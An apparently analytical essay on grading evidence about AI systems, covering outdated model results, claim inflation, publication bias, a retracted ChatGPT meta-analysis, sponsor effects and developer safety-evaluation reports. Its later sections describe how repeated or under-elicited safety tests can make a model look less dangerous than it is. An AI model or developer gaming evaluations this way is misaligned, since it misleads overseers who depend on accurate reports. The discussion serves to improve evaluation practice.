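Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much less able to neutralise it. Nobody had run a trial against the new variants, but the guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the treatments. Guyatt and colleagues use this example to show how sound evidence can lose its relevance without anyone finding a mistake in it.

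Evidence about AI systems can become outdated in the same way, and usually faster. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about a specific configuration, not about AI in general. Applying a trial result from a mid-2025 model to a late-2026 model therefore requires an argument about what caused the result and whether that cause is still present.

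The argument that results from older models still apply to newer ones is fairly good for the Turkish experiment, although GPT-4 dates from 2023. If pupils learned less because they could get answers without thinking, a model that gives better answers won't solve the problem and may make it worse. The argument is poor for the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues attribute part of the result to model errors and to novices' difficulty in getting good answers. Both may have changed since the summer of 2025.

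Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability goes out of date sooner than evidence that it has one. If an old model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably could too, unless better safeguards prevent it. But the successor may give them a lot of help even if the old model gave little.

Rating evidence down according to the model's age is simple but crude. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications and preprints, notes that a later model may perform similarly and that an old result may still be the best evidence available. It proposes that authors state which models their claims cover and how current those models are. Model progress may also affect some outcomes a great deal and others hardly at all. In *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, the effect on learning did not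 differ significantly between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because coursework rarely needed the newer model's abilities. But METR's results for software developers went from a 19% slowdown to an apparent speed-up within a year.

A bridging test deals with this more directly. Testers run the old and new models on the same inexpensive tasks, chosen because they depend on whatever limited the old model in the trial. If the new model does about equally well, the trial still applies with a small deduction. If it does much better, the trial no longer supports a claim of safety. The laboratory tests of the covid antibodies served this purpose. But a bridging test is itself a surrogate, and a benchmark can't separate the models if both score near the maximum. Researchers could check the bridging test by including the old model as an extra group in the next trial. According to the METR post, adding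 a model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

Living reviews shorten the delay between a literature search and its publication. For *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) planned to repeat their search for studies of generative AI in mathematics learning every two months. They mention a conventional meta-analysis that came out a year after its literature search and included only three experiments on generative AI in mathematics. The first version of their own review, from January 2026, included 15 studies and found a small positive effect of 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.58. But trials may lag behind the models, and if every new trial tests a model that schools no longer use, even an up-to-date review will contain only indirect evidence.

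Bridging tests seem the best of these options for safety claims, where a wrong assumption about the new model could cause harm. For claims of benefit, a living review that records the model used in each study may be enough. Rating evidence down for age alone is a fallback for when nobody has compared the models.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Even when researchers describe their results accurately, the claim may become stronger in the abstract and stronger again in a headline. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this claim drift. In the results section of the computer study, for example, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The abstract describes the same 89.6% as having "reported little difficulty", which treats participants who didn't mention a problem as if they had reported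 not having one.

Li proposes a ladder in which the evidence for a claim determines how it may be worded. Li designed it for scientific findings made with AI's help but intends it as a template for other fields to adapt.

| Level | What one may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A possible mechanism or candidate | Plausibility and consistency with the literature |
| 1 | Support from a model or simulation | Computational checks |
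| 2 | Support in this experiment | A controlled experiment |
| 3 | Support from independent data | Another laboratory, group of people or dataset |
| 4 | A causal mechanism | Interventions and negative controls |
| 5 | A regularity that holds within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| 6 | Readiness for practical use | Evidence of safety and efficacy, with external validation |

The underlying rule is that evidence *E* permits claim *C* only if the support it gives covers everything the claim requires:

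$$\mathrm{Sup}(E, C) \succeq \mathrm{Req}(C)$$

Support for a claim has several dimensions, including how direct the test was, whether anyone has reproduced the result, and how large the effect is. A large effect therefore doesn't make up for an indirect test. Li also wants authors to state, alongside each claim, the next stronger claim that their evidence doesn't justify.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models "substantially uplift novices on biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners". Their evidence is a controlled experiment, which puts it at level 2. The permitted wording would be something like "In this experiment, novices with leading models from early 2025 were more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with the internet alone", paired with a disclaimer that the experiment did not show that novices can do the corresponding laboratory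 work. The paper's title specifies computer tasks, and Zhang and colleagues call the transfer to the laboratory an open question. But they also suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge, which people acquire by doing, and their study couldn't test the hands-on part of that knowledge.

Applying the ladder revealed the overstatement, but the ladder doesn't suit this kind of study well. It places causation after replication, although a randomised experiment can show that AI caused an improvement before anyone has replicated it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, handles this better. It ranks claims by how consequential they are, from reading a line of a CV correctly to selecting a candidate, and requires a suitable study design for a causal claim at any level. Authors must claim no more than the most consequential level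 their evidence supports.

Li's ladder also has no obvious place for a claim that something will not happen. "The model may help novices" is a modest claim that belongs near the bottom, while "The model does not help novices" is ambitious and needs far more evidence, although a developer could present it as merely a null result.

Li does not test whether two readers would assign the same claim to the same level. Feng's proposal for medical journals is narrower and would be easier to enforce. Authors who claim clinical usefulness should name the level of evidence they reached, and only those who measured care or patients' outcomes should write that a model improves care. None of the 177 studies in the audit could have claimed an improvement in care under that rule.

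## Unpublished studies, conflicting results and small samples

Reviewers can check every trial of an AI tutor for bias, confirm that each one measured the right outcome, and still get a wrong answer when they pool the results. Some trials may be unpublished because they found no effect. The published ones may contradict each other, or have too few pupils to settle the question even when combined. GRADE covers these problems under publication bias, inconsistency and imprecision, and research on AI and learning has all three.

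### How missing studies create an effect

Suppose an AI tutor does nothing for learning, and many research teams each test it on 100 pupils, half of whom get the tutor. Chance will still move each team's estimate away from zero, typically by about 0.2 standard deviations. This figure is the standard error. To be statistically significant in the tutor's favour, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39, and one trial in 40 will do so by luck. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be

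$$0.2 \times \frac{\phi(1.96)}{1 - \Phi(1.96)} = 0.2 \times \frac{0.0584}{0.025} \approx 0.47$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at 1.96 and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. Reviewers who pooled ten such trials would report an effect of 0.47 with a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.59, and every one of the ten papers might be honest and competent.

If the tutor's true effect were 0.2, the published average would be 0.50, so someone who saw only the published trials could hardly tell a useful tutor from a useless one. The share of trials published would differ, at 17% for the useful tutor and 2.5% for the useless one, but nobody can calculate that share without a record of the unpublished trials.

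Real journals are not that strict, but some make their preferences clear. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, as The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) reports. A researcher whose trial found no benefit might reasonably not submit it. The article also counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which report substantial benefits. O'Neill audited 14 of them and, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, judged that none had sufficiently assessed publication bias.

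### Funnel plots and selection models

The usual check for missing studies is a funnel plot, a chart with one dot per study. The horizontal axis shows the effect and the vertical axis the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so a complete set should look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, the bottom left corner will have few dots. Egger's test checks whether the funnel is lopsided.

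A funnel plot can be asymmetric for reasons other than publication bias. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled studies of AI coding assistants. Egger's test showed strong asymmetry in the productivity studies, but trim-and-fill, a method that adds mirror images of studies with no counterpart on the other side of the plot, added none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from real differences between studies. That is plausible, since the average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments and 0.01 in studies of open-source projects. Still, the studies at lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and the rest 0.50, which is not reassuring, although the difference was not statistically significant.

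A funnel plot can look symmetrical even when studies are missing. In *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), Bartoš and Schimmack simulated 300 studies with a true average effect of 0.30, then gave each negative or non-significant result a 50% chance of deletion. This removed 118 studies, but Egger's test for funnel-plot asymmetry did not detect the loss. A plain meta-analysis of the remaining 182 studies gave an effect of 0.36, while a selection model, which adjusts for missing results, gave 0.31.

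Selection models test for a sudden change in the number of results at the threshold for significance. Chance and real differences between studies should produce a smooth spread, so a sudden change there suggests that somebody held results back. The model estimates how much less likely non-significant results were to be published and gives the published ones more weight to compensate, so if half are missing, each published one counts roughly twice.

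The selection model did well in the simulation partly because the pattern of missing results matched its assumption exactly. Bartoš and Schimmack also reanalysed 37 real trials that tried to change people's behaviour by comparing them with their peers. In those trials, the gap in the results was at zero, which suggests that researchers or journals had favoured positive results whether or not they were significant. The simple selection model missed this bias. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis avoids relying on one such assumption by fitting many models, with and without a real effect and with different kinds of publication bias, and giving the most weight to those that predict the data best. It reduced the estimated average effect of the 37 trials from 0.17 to about zero.

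Any such adjustment is an informed guess about unpublished studies. The problem is also much older than research on chatbots. Bartoš et al. (2023) applied the method to psychology in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* and found that more than 60% of the meta-analyses had notably overstated the evidence for an effect.

### A retracted meta-analysis

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported an effect size of 0.867 on learning performance, which would put the average student with ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of the control group. The paper appeared in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, a journal from the publisher of Nature. Readers accessed it almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts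 Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). It was eventually accessed 492,000 times and cited 270 times, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

The 51 studies all came out within 27 months of ChatGPT's release. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi told 404 Media that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and a year or more to publish. Tuomi also pointed out that 33 of the studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each group, a measured effect has to be nearly 0.5 standard deviations to reach significance, so if the true benefit is modest, small studies that find a significant benefit will exaggerate it.

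In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, asked the journal to consider retracting the paper because they had found numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the studies. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that the paper's own chart of the individual results implied an average of about 0.5, not 0.867, and that one of the 51 studies had itself been retracted.

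František Bartoš and colleagues raised the other problem in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. After they adjusted for missing studies, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. This doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students. The adjustment also can't correct wrongly copied numbers, so the reanalysis is better as a criticism of the original paper than as an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

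The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The retraction notice cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and conclusions, and said Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. It did not mention publication bias. A meta-analysis with the same missing studies but no copying errors might well still be in print, and similar averages are easy to find. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* combined 12 meta-analyses and reported an effect of 0.74, but combining meta-analyses doesn't add the studies that all of them lack.

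### How much the effects differ

In a much larger analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect to 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure. The adjusted average had a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.000 to 0.323.

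An average gain of 0.196 would be well worth having, but a school can't count on getting the average. Most modern meta-analyses assume that each study has its own true effect, because tutors, pupils and subjects differ. The variance of those true effects around their average *μ* is the between-study variance, *τ*². Reviewers can use it to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall 95% of the time:

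$$\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\mu)^2}$$

The prediction interval for the 1,840 effects runs from −1.521 to 1.908, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 (the width, 3.429, divided by 2 × 1.96). The average effect, 0.196, is therefore only about 0.22 standard deviations above zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 41% of them are negative, so a school that picked one of these uses of AI at random would have roughly a 40% chance of making learning worse, even though the average effect is positive.

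That is probably too pessimistic. The between-study variance includes all differences in results that are not due to chance, including those caused by copying errors, confounded control groups, and outcomes as different as exam scores and anxiety. A few implausibly large gains also widen the interval in both directions, because the distribution is assumed to be symmetrical. Hardly any teaching method leaves pupils one and a half standard deviations behind. The width of the interval is better evidence that the studies are not all about the same question. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told The Hechinger Report that pooling every use of AI in education is like asking whether mathematics education is effective.

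Under GRADE, reviewers rate evidence down for disagreement between studies only when they cannot explain it, so they should look for an explanation first. Bartoš and colleagues could not identify any subgroup with consistent benefits. Walker, Fesler and colleagues had better studies for their November 2026 update of the Stanford review. Of 868 new papers, 32 met their standard, which brought the total to 52. They conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use consistently improves learning.

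In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it, and kept part of their lead a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, and those who chose tutoring may have been keener to learn, which could explain why their gains lasted.

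Many reviews describe inconsistency with I² alone. It is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences instead of chance:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here *s* is the typical standard error of a study. Unfortunately, I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much their effects differ, as in the meta-analysis of coding assistants. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three, using the two formulas above and a bell curve.

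| | Productivity | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) |
| I² | 99% | 86% |
| Between-study variance *τ*² | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Typical standard error | About 0.05 | About 0.20 |
| Prediction interval | −0.62 to 1.28 | −0.90 to 1.18 |
| Chance of a negative effect in a new setting | About 25% | About 40% |

The true effects varied slightly more in the learning studies than in the productivity studies, although the I² values alone would suggest the opposite. The learning studies have a lower I² because they were less precise. The mismatch can be much larger. Suppose the average effect of a tutor is 0.2 and nearly all true effects lie between 0.14 and 0.26. Trials with 10,000 pupils per group would give an I² of about 82%, even though every school benefits by much the same amount. If the true effects instead ranged from −0.2 to 0.6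 and the trials had 20 pupils per group, I² would be only about 29%.

Reviewers should therefore also look at the individual results. If the estimates are close together, their intervals overlap and all are large enough to matter, a high I² is no reason to rate the evidence down. In the learning studies, Maier and colleagues found that the results depended significantly on whether students could use AI during the exam. Reviewers interested in unaided learning should analyse the studies with AI-free exams separately, instead of pooling both kinds of study and rating the evidence down for inconsistency.

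### How many pupils are enough

To judge imprecision, GRADE reviewers choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the confidence interval includes values on both sides of it. The two imaginary tutor trials from the start had a pooled effect of 0.26, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.44. If a school would welcome any gain, the threshold is zero and the whole interval is above it. If the tutor is worth its price only if the effect is above 0.1, the interval crosses the threshold and the rating usually drops one level. Because the threshold can change the rating, reviewers should choose it before they see the results.

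An interval that clears the threshold can still be a fluke if few people took part. Reviewers therefore also ask whether the studies together have as many participants as one well-planned trial would need, a number known as the optimal information size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

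Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 pupils per group, or 780 in total, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires four times as many. The two tutor trials have 500 pupils combined.

Even a trial with thousands of students may give an imprecise estimate. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes whose instructors designed their own AI tools. The students' results in AI-free exams improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes, and students in a class share a teacher and an exam. If they had assigned 7,200 students individually, it would have been about 0.05 on either side of the estimate. The experimental data on learning came from only 44 class-terms (one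 class in one term), alongside records from earlier terms. Li and colleagues call the gain sizable and compare it with a median of 0.10 in trials of school programmes. Their interval excludes zero but includes 0.10, so a panel that used 0.10 as its threshold would rate the evidence down for imprecision.

Imprecision matters just as much when a study finds no significant effect. The interval for learning to program with AI, from −0.18 to 0.47, includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so a school can learn very little from the result. A September 2026 study by Nick Huntington-Klein, listed by Stanford SCALE, found that educational use of ChatGPT changed high school test scores by no more than roughly 0.04. A headline could describe both results as "no significant effect", but the second, if unbiased, rules out any gain that a school would notice.

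### Registering studies and model evaluations

Medicine's main remedy for missing studies is the trial registry, a public database in which researchers describe a trial, its main outcome and its planned size before they enrol anyone. Reviewers can then count the trials that never reported results and see whether the main outcome changed. Some researchers on AI and learning already register their studies, including Contractor and Reyes for their essay experiment and Li and colleagues for their trial. Li and colleagues disclose that their main regressions are slightly simpler than those in their published plan, and that the planned regressions give nearly identical results.

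A registry lets readers see that a result is missing, but not what the result was. Registered reports go further, because the journal accepts a study based on its plan and commits to publishing whatever the researchers find. Neither improves a poor design. Researchers can register a trial with 30 students, an unfair control group and a questionnaire as the outcome measure, then carry it out exactly as planned. Maier and colleagues preregistered their meta-analysis, but that could not improve the ten learning studies in it, three of which let the AI group use AI in the final test.

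Model evaluations need a different kind of registry from school trials, because developers can easily run them without reporting the results. A school trial is hard to hide because it needs pupils, parents' consent and months of teaching, whereas a developer can run a safety test in an hour and leave no trace outside the company. Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and its developer runs a 200-request test 20 times, changing settings that make no real difference. On average, the best of the 20 runs will show a compliance rate of about 2.4%. Staff who report that run may sincerely believe they have found better settings.

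A dated plan would not prevent this, since the developer could run the test privately before registering the plan. Someone other than the developer has to provide the record. An outside body could hold the test questions, run them on request, and publish the number of runs next to each score. Before the final model was ready, the developer would register which tests counted towards the release decision, how hard the testers would try to make the model succeed, and what result would delay the release. For tests of dangerous biology, the body could keep the plan secret and publish only its digital fingerprint, which would later prove that nobody had altered the plan.

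Developers could still practise on similar questions of their own, so the count of runs would be a minimum. Partway through a study, testers may discover a new way to make a model misbehave, so the registry could let them add tests, marked as late additions, but not withdraw any.

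## Developer-funded studies and outside audits

A registry would make it harder for developers to hide failed tests, but it would do little about choices they make before testing, such as which rival product to use for comparison. Those choices can favour the developer's product even if no one falsifies data. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how much sponsors affect results. Hardly anyone has tried this for AI, although much of the evidence about AI models comes from their developers.

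### How a sponsor can shape a result

A drug usually looks better compared with a placebo than with the best existing drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. The maker of an AI tutor can likewise choose whether to compare it with a textbook, a free chatbot or a rival tutor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that some AI companies have compared their models' scores with outdated scores for competitors' models.

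The sponsor also chooses which outcomes to measure. If a company had run the Turkish experiment and measured only practice scores, it could have truthfully reported a 48% gain from the chatbot, even though it left pupils worse at exams they took without help.

Results can also depend on when the researchers stop. Eedi, a British company with an online mathematics platform, ran a two-year trial of the platform in 20 schools with 3,448 pupils. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports no clear effect after six months, an effect size of 0.17 after twelve, 0.46 after eighteen, and about 0.3 after twenty-four months. A company that could choose the end date after seeing the results would have stopped at eighteen months. Eedi had registered its plan, used outside evaluators, and reported all four results.

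Stopping early is even riskier if the sponsor keeps checking for a significant result. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, a product that does nothing has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of them.

Even when a bad result appears in print, the wording can soften it. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, uses the example of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial that Merck funded, patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications than patients on an older drug, naproxen, but five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published paper reported the heart attack figures but suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its cardiovascular risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. McCaslin and colleagues accuse Merck of purposely obscuring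 data about the drug, so the company may have done more than soften the wording.

The sponsor of a study decides which results to release. Some AI developers have published dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards in place. These results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

### Sponsorship effects in medicine

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the review's main results. A ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

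| Finding | Papers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

If half of the studies without industry sponsorship favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate certainty for efficacy results and low certainty for conclusions. They had too little evidence on harms to show a difference in either direction.

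The faults that reviewers normally look for did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding (ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments miss.

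Some of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to pay for a large trial only after a drug has done well in smaller ones. Their trials might then succeed more often even if they ran them perfectly. This can't easily explain the last row of the table, which compares each study's conclusions with its own results, because testing a promising drug should not make researchers describe their findings less accurately.

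Researchers' personal ties to a company may matter too. Slides from a Cochrane group cite an analysis of 195 drug trials in which the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when the lead researchers had ties to the manufacturer (interval 1.65 to 7.7). At that ratio, if half of the trials without such ties were positive, about 78% of the trials with them would be.

### Does funding belong in a risk-of-bias tool?

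Lisa Bero, a Cochrane reviewer, wanted Cochrane to add study funding as an item in its risk-of-bias tool. Jonathan Sterne, who helped design the tool, argued against this at a Cochrane meeting in Quebec City in September 2013.

Bero's best argument is that sponsorship predicts favourable results even when a study passes every item on the checklist, so the checklist must be missing something. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* collects comments on the tool, including Bero's. Bero accuses opponents of assuming that reviewers can identify and measure every mechanism of bias. But reviewers rarely have the documents to find out what a sponsor did. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* (2022) therefore recommends treating sponsorship itself as a risk of bias. Reviewers would still include sponsored studies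 but take the funding into account when judging the evidence as a whole.

Sterne agrees that conflicts of interest are a huge problem but thinks the funding item would misplace the blame. Drug companies employ experienced staff who follow detailed procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their trials were more often flawed or fraudulent. Problems usually come from badly chosen comparisons or unpublished results. For example, each published trial of the flu drug Tamiflu may have been accurate, but a meta-analysis of them was biased because it almost certainly lacked the negative trials. Marking down every published trial would not recover the missing ones. Sterne would instead have reviewers report conflicts of interest in every review, search harder for unpublished results when a company supplied most of the evidence, and compare all available treatments with one another.

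Cochrane left funding out of RoB 2 and began work on a separate tool, the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Reviewers use it to judge whether there is "notable concern" about a trial's funders and researchers, and how good the information behind that judgement is. Lundh (2018), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews*, reports that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had already included funding or conflicts of interest in their bias assessments.

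Sterne is probably right about where the bias arises, but his solution works only if reviewers can look for it. In medicine they can often check registries, protocols and regulators' files. Reviewers of AI evaluations usually have nothing comparable, which makes Bero's argument stronger for AI than it was for drugs. As a workable compromise, reviewers could treat developer funding as a reason to check the comparison, the outcome and the stopping rule, and to look for missing results. If the developer has not released enough information for those checks, they would lower the rating by one level. A developer that released the information could then avoid this reduction, and reviewers would not count the same fault twice.

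### A developer's trial of its own tutor

A trial by Google and Eedi shows that a developer can run a good study of its own product. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025.

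Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and anyone who got the first question in a unit wrong received help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get written hints and 74 to get tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 needed a tutor, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by one. In the LearnLM sessions, the human tutor approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

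| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after getting help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question in the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The design has several strengths. A computer marked the answers. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. Google and Eedi tested LearnLM against written hints, which it beat easily, and also against experienced, qualified teachers, which was a demanding comparison.

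The most interesting result is LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two kinds of tutoring may have been equally good. The researchers reasonably express this uncertainty as a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, but they also call the lead "a clear advantage", and the abstract reports it without the interval. A GRADE panel would probably rate this comparison down for imprecision.

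The panel would also have to consider indirectness. The next unit tested a related topic on Eedi's own platform, so success there is a surrogate for lasting learning. The researchers acknowledge they could not isolate LearnLM's cumulative effect because the same pupils switched between the two kinds of tutoring. The trial also can't show how well LearnLM would do without a teacher checking its messages.

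The researchers report five factual errors and no harmful content in 3,617 drafted messages, an error rate of 0.1%. But in their review after the trial, the tutors looked only at the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten. Any mistake a tutor had approved during a session would have gone uncounted, so the 0.1% is a minimum.

Eedi's publicity contained a stronger claim than the paper. Eedi described the research as exploratory in the headline of its press release, but in the same release, which AM 590 The Answer also carried, its chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI could safely deliver tutoring of the same quality at scale. In a later newsletter, Eedi described it as a small first study and "not definitive proof that AI tutoring works", and mentioned another trial of its platform that found a smaller, non-significant effect.

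The follow-up trial addresses several of these limits. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), Eedi planned to assign each of 1,200 pupils to one kind of help for a whole term and measure their progress with STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. Eedi registered the trial four days before the tutoring was due to start and expected results by September 2026. It chose the sample size mainly to compare two versions of the AI tutor, one of which has information about the pupil's past work. Each of those groups has 375 pupils, while the human-tutor group has 225, so the comparison of AI with human tutors will be less precise. Comparing the two versions helps a developer decide which to build, but a school may care more about whether either is as good as a teacher.

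### Productivity reports based on users' estimates

A company that sells an AI assistant for office work can produce a much weaker kind of study at little cost. Suppose it invites 10,000 users to take a survey, and the 2,000 who reply say the assistant saves them an average of 50 minutes a day. The company then reports that its product saves workers 50 minutes a day.

People who like an AI assistant are more likely to answer a survey about it. If 2,000 respondents save an average of 50 minutes but the other 8,000 users save only ten, the overall average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 minutes. Customers who tried the assistant and cancelled may not have received the survey at all. Respondents also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial got badly wrong.

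A GRADE panel would rate this evidence very low even if a university had run the survey, because the main problem is the design.

The company could produce much better evidence without spending much more. A large customer often can't train everyone at once when it introduces the assistant. If the customer chose at random which teams went first, the company could compare their records of finished work and corrections with those of the teams still waiting. Publishing the plan beforehand would prevent the company from reporting only the departments where the assistant did well.

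### How little is known about sponsorship in AI research

Nobody appears to have compared developer-funded AI studies with independent ones, as Lundh and colleagues did for industry-funded studies in medicine, so the size of any sponsorship effect is unknown. Sorting AI studies by sponsorship would be hard. Most clinical trial reports declare their funding, but a university team studying AI may have no grant from a developer and still depend on it for free computing credits, early access to a model, or a co-author's salary.

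The closest evidence to a direct measurement comes from a few cases in which someone scored a model again and got a different result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives three. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had obtained 0.51. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own results to allow the model several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72.

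These cases show that a developer's choices can greatly change a score, but not how often this happens or whether developers do it on purpose. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, and Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind published the higher score itself.

A study of whether sponsorship affects test results would need to separate claims about usefulness from claims about danger. A developer benefits from high scores when it is selling a model and from low scores when it is arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Researchers could take every major model released in a year, pick a random sample of the developers' tests, and have outsiders repeat them using their own methods to elicit the model's abilities. If sponsorship matters, the developers' scores should be higher than the outsiders' on tests of usefulness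 and lower on tests of danger. Finding only the lower danger scores would be harder to interpret, since a developer in a hurry might unintentionally fail to elicit a model's full abilities.

### Results that don't support the conclusion

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers don't explain in their reports why the results imply safety. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but did not explain why it thought the model was below its high-risk threshold. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing the model with people. For one set of three cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of them.

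The companies may still have been right. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who had models of that generation, including o3, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. But that result came later, and the 2025 reports did not contain the argument. Even if the companies' conclusion was correct, it did not follow from the evidence they published, so it gives readers little reason to trust their next one.

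STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is meant to fix this. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers who follow it describe the test, the exact model, any active safeguards, the elicitation and the uncertainty in the scores. They also give an example question, compare the model with people where possible, and state which results would have changed their conclusion. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

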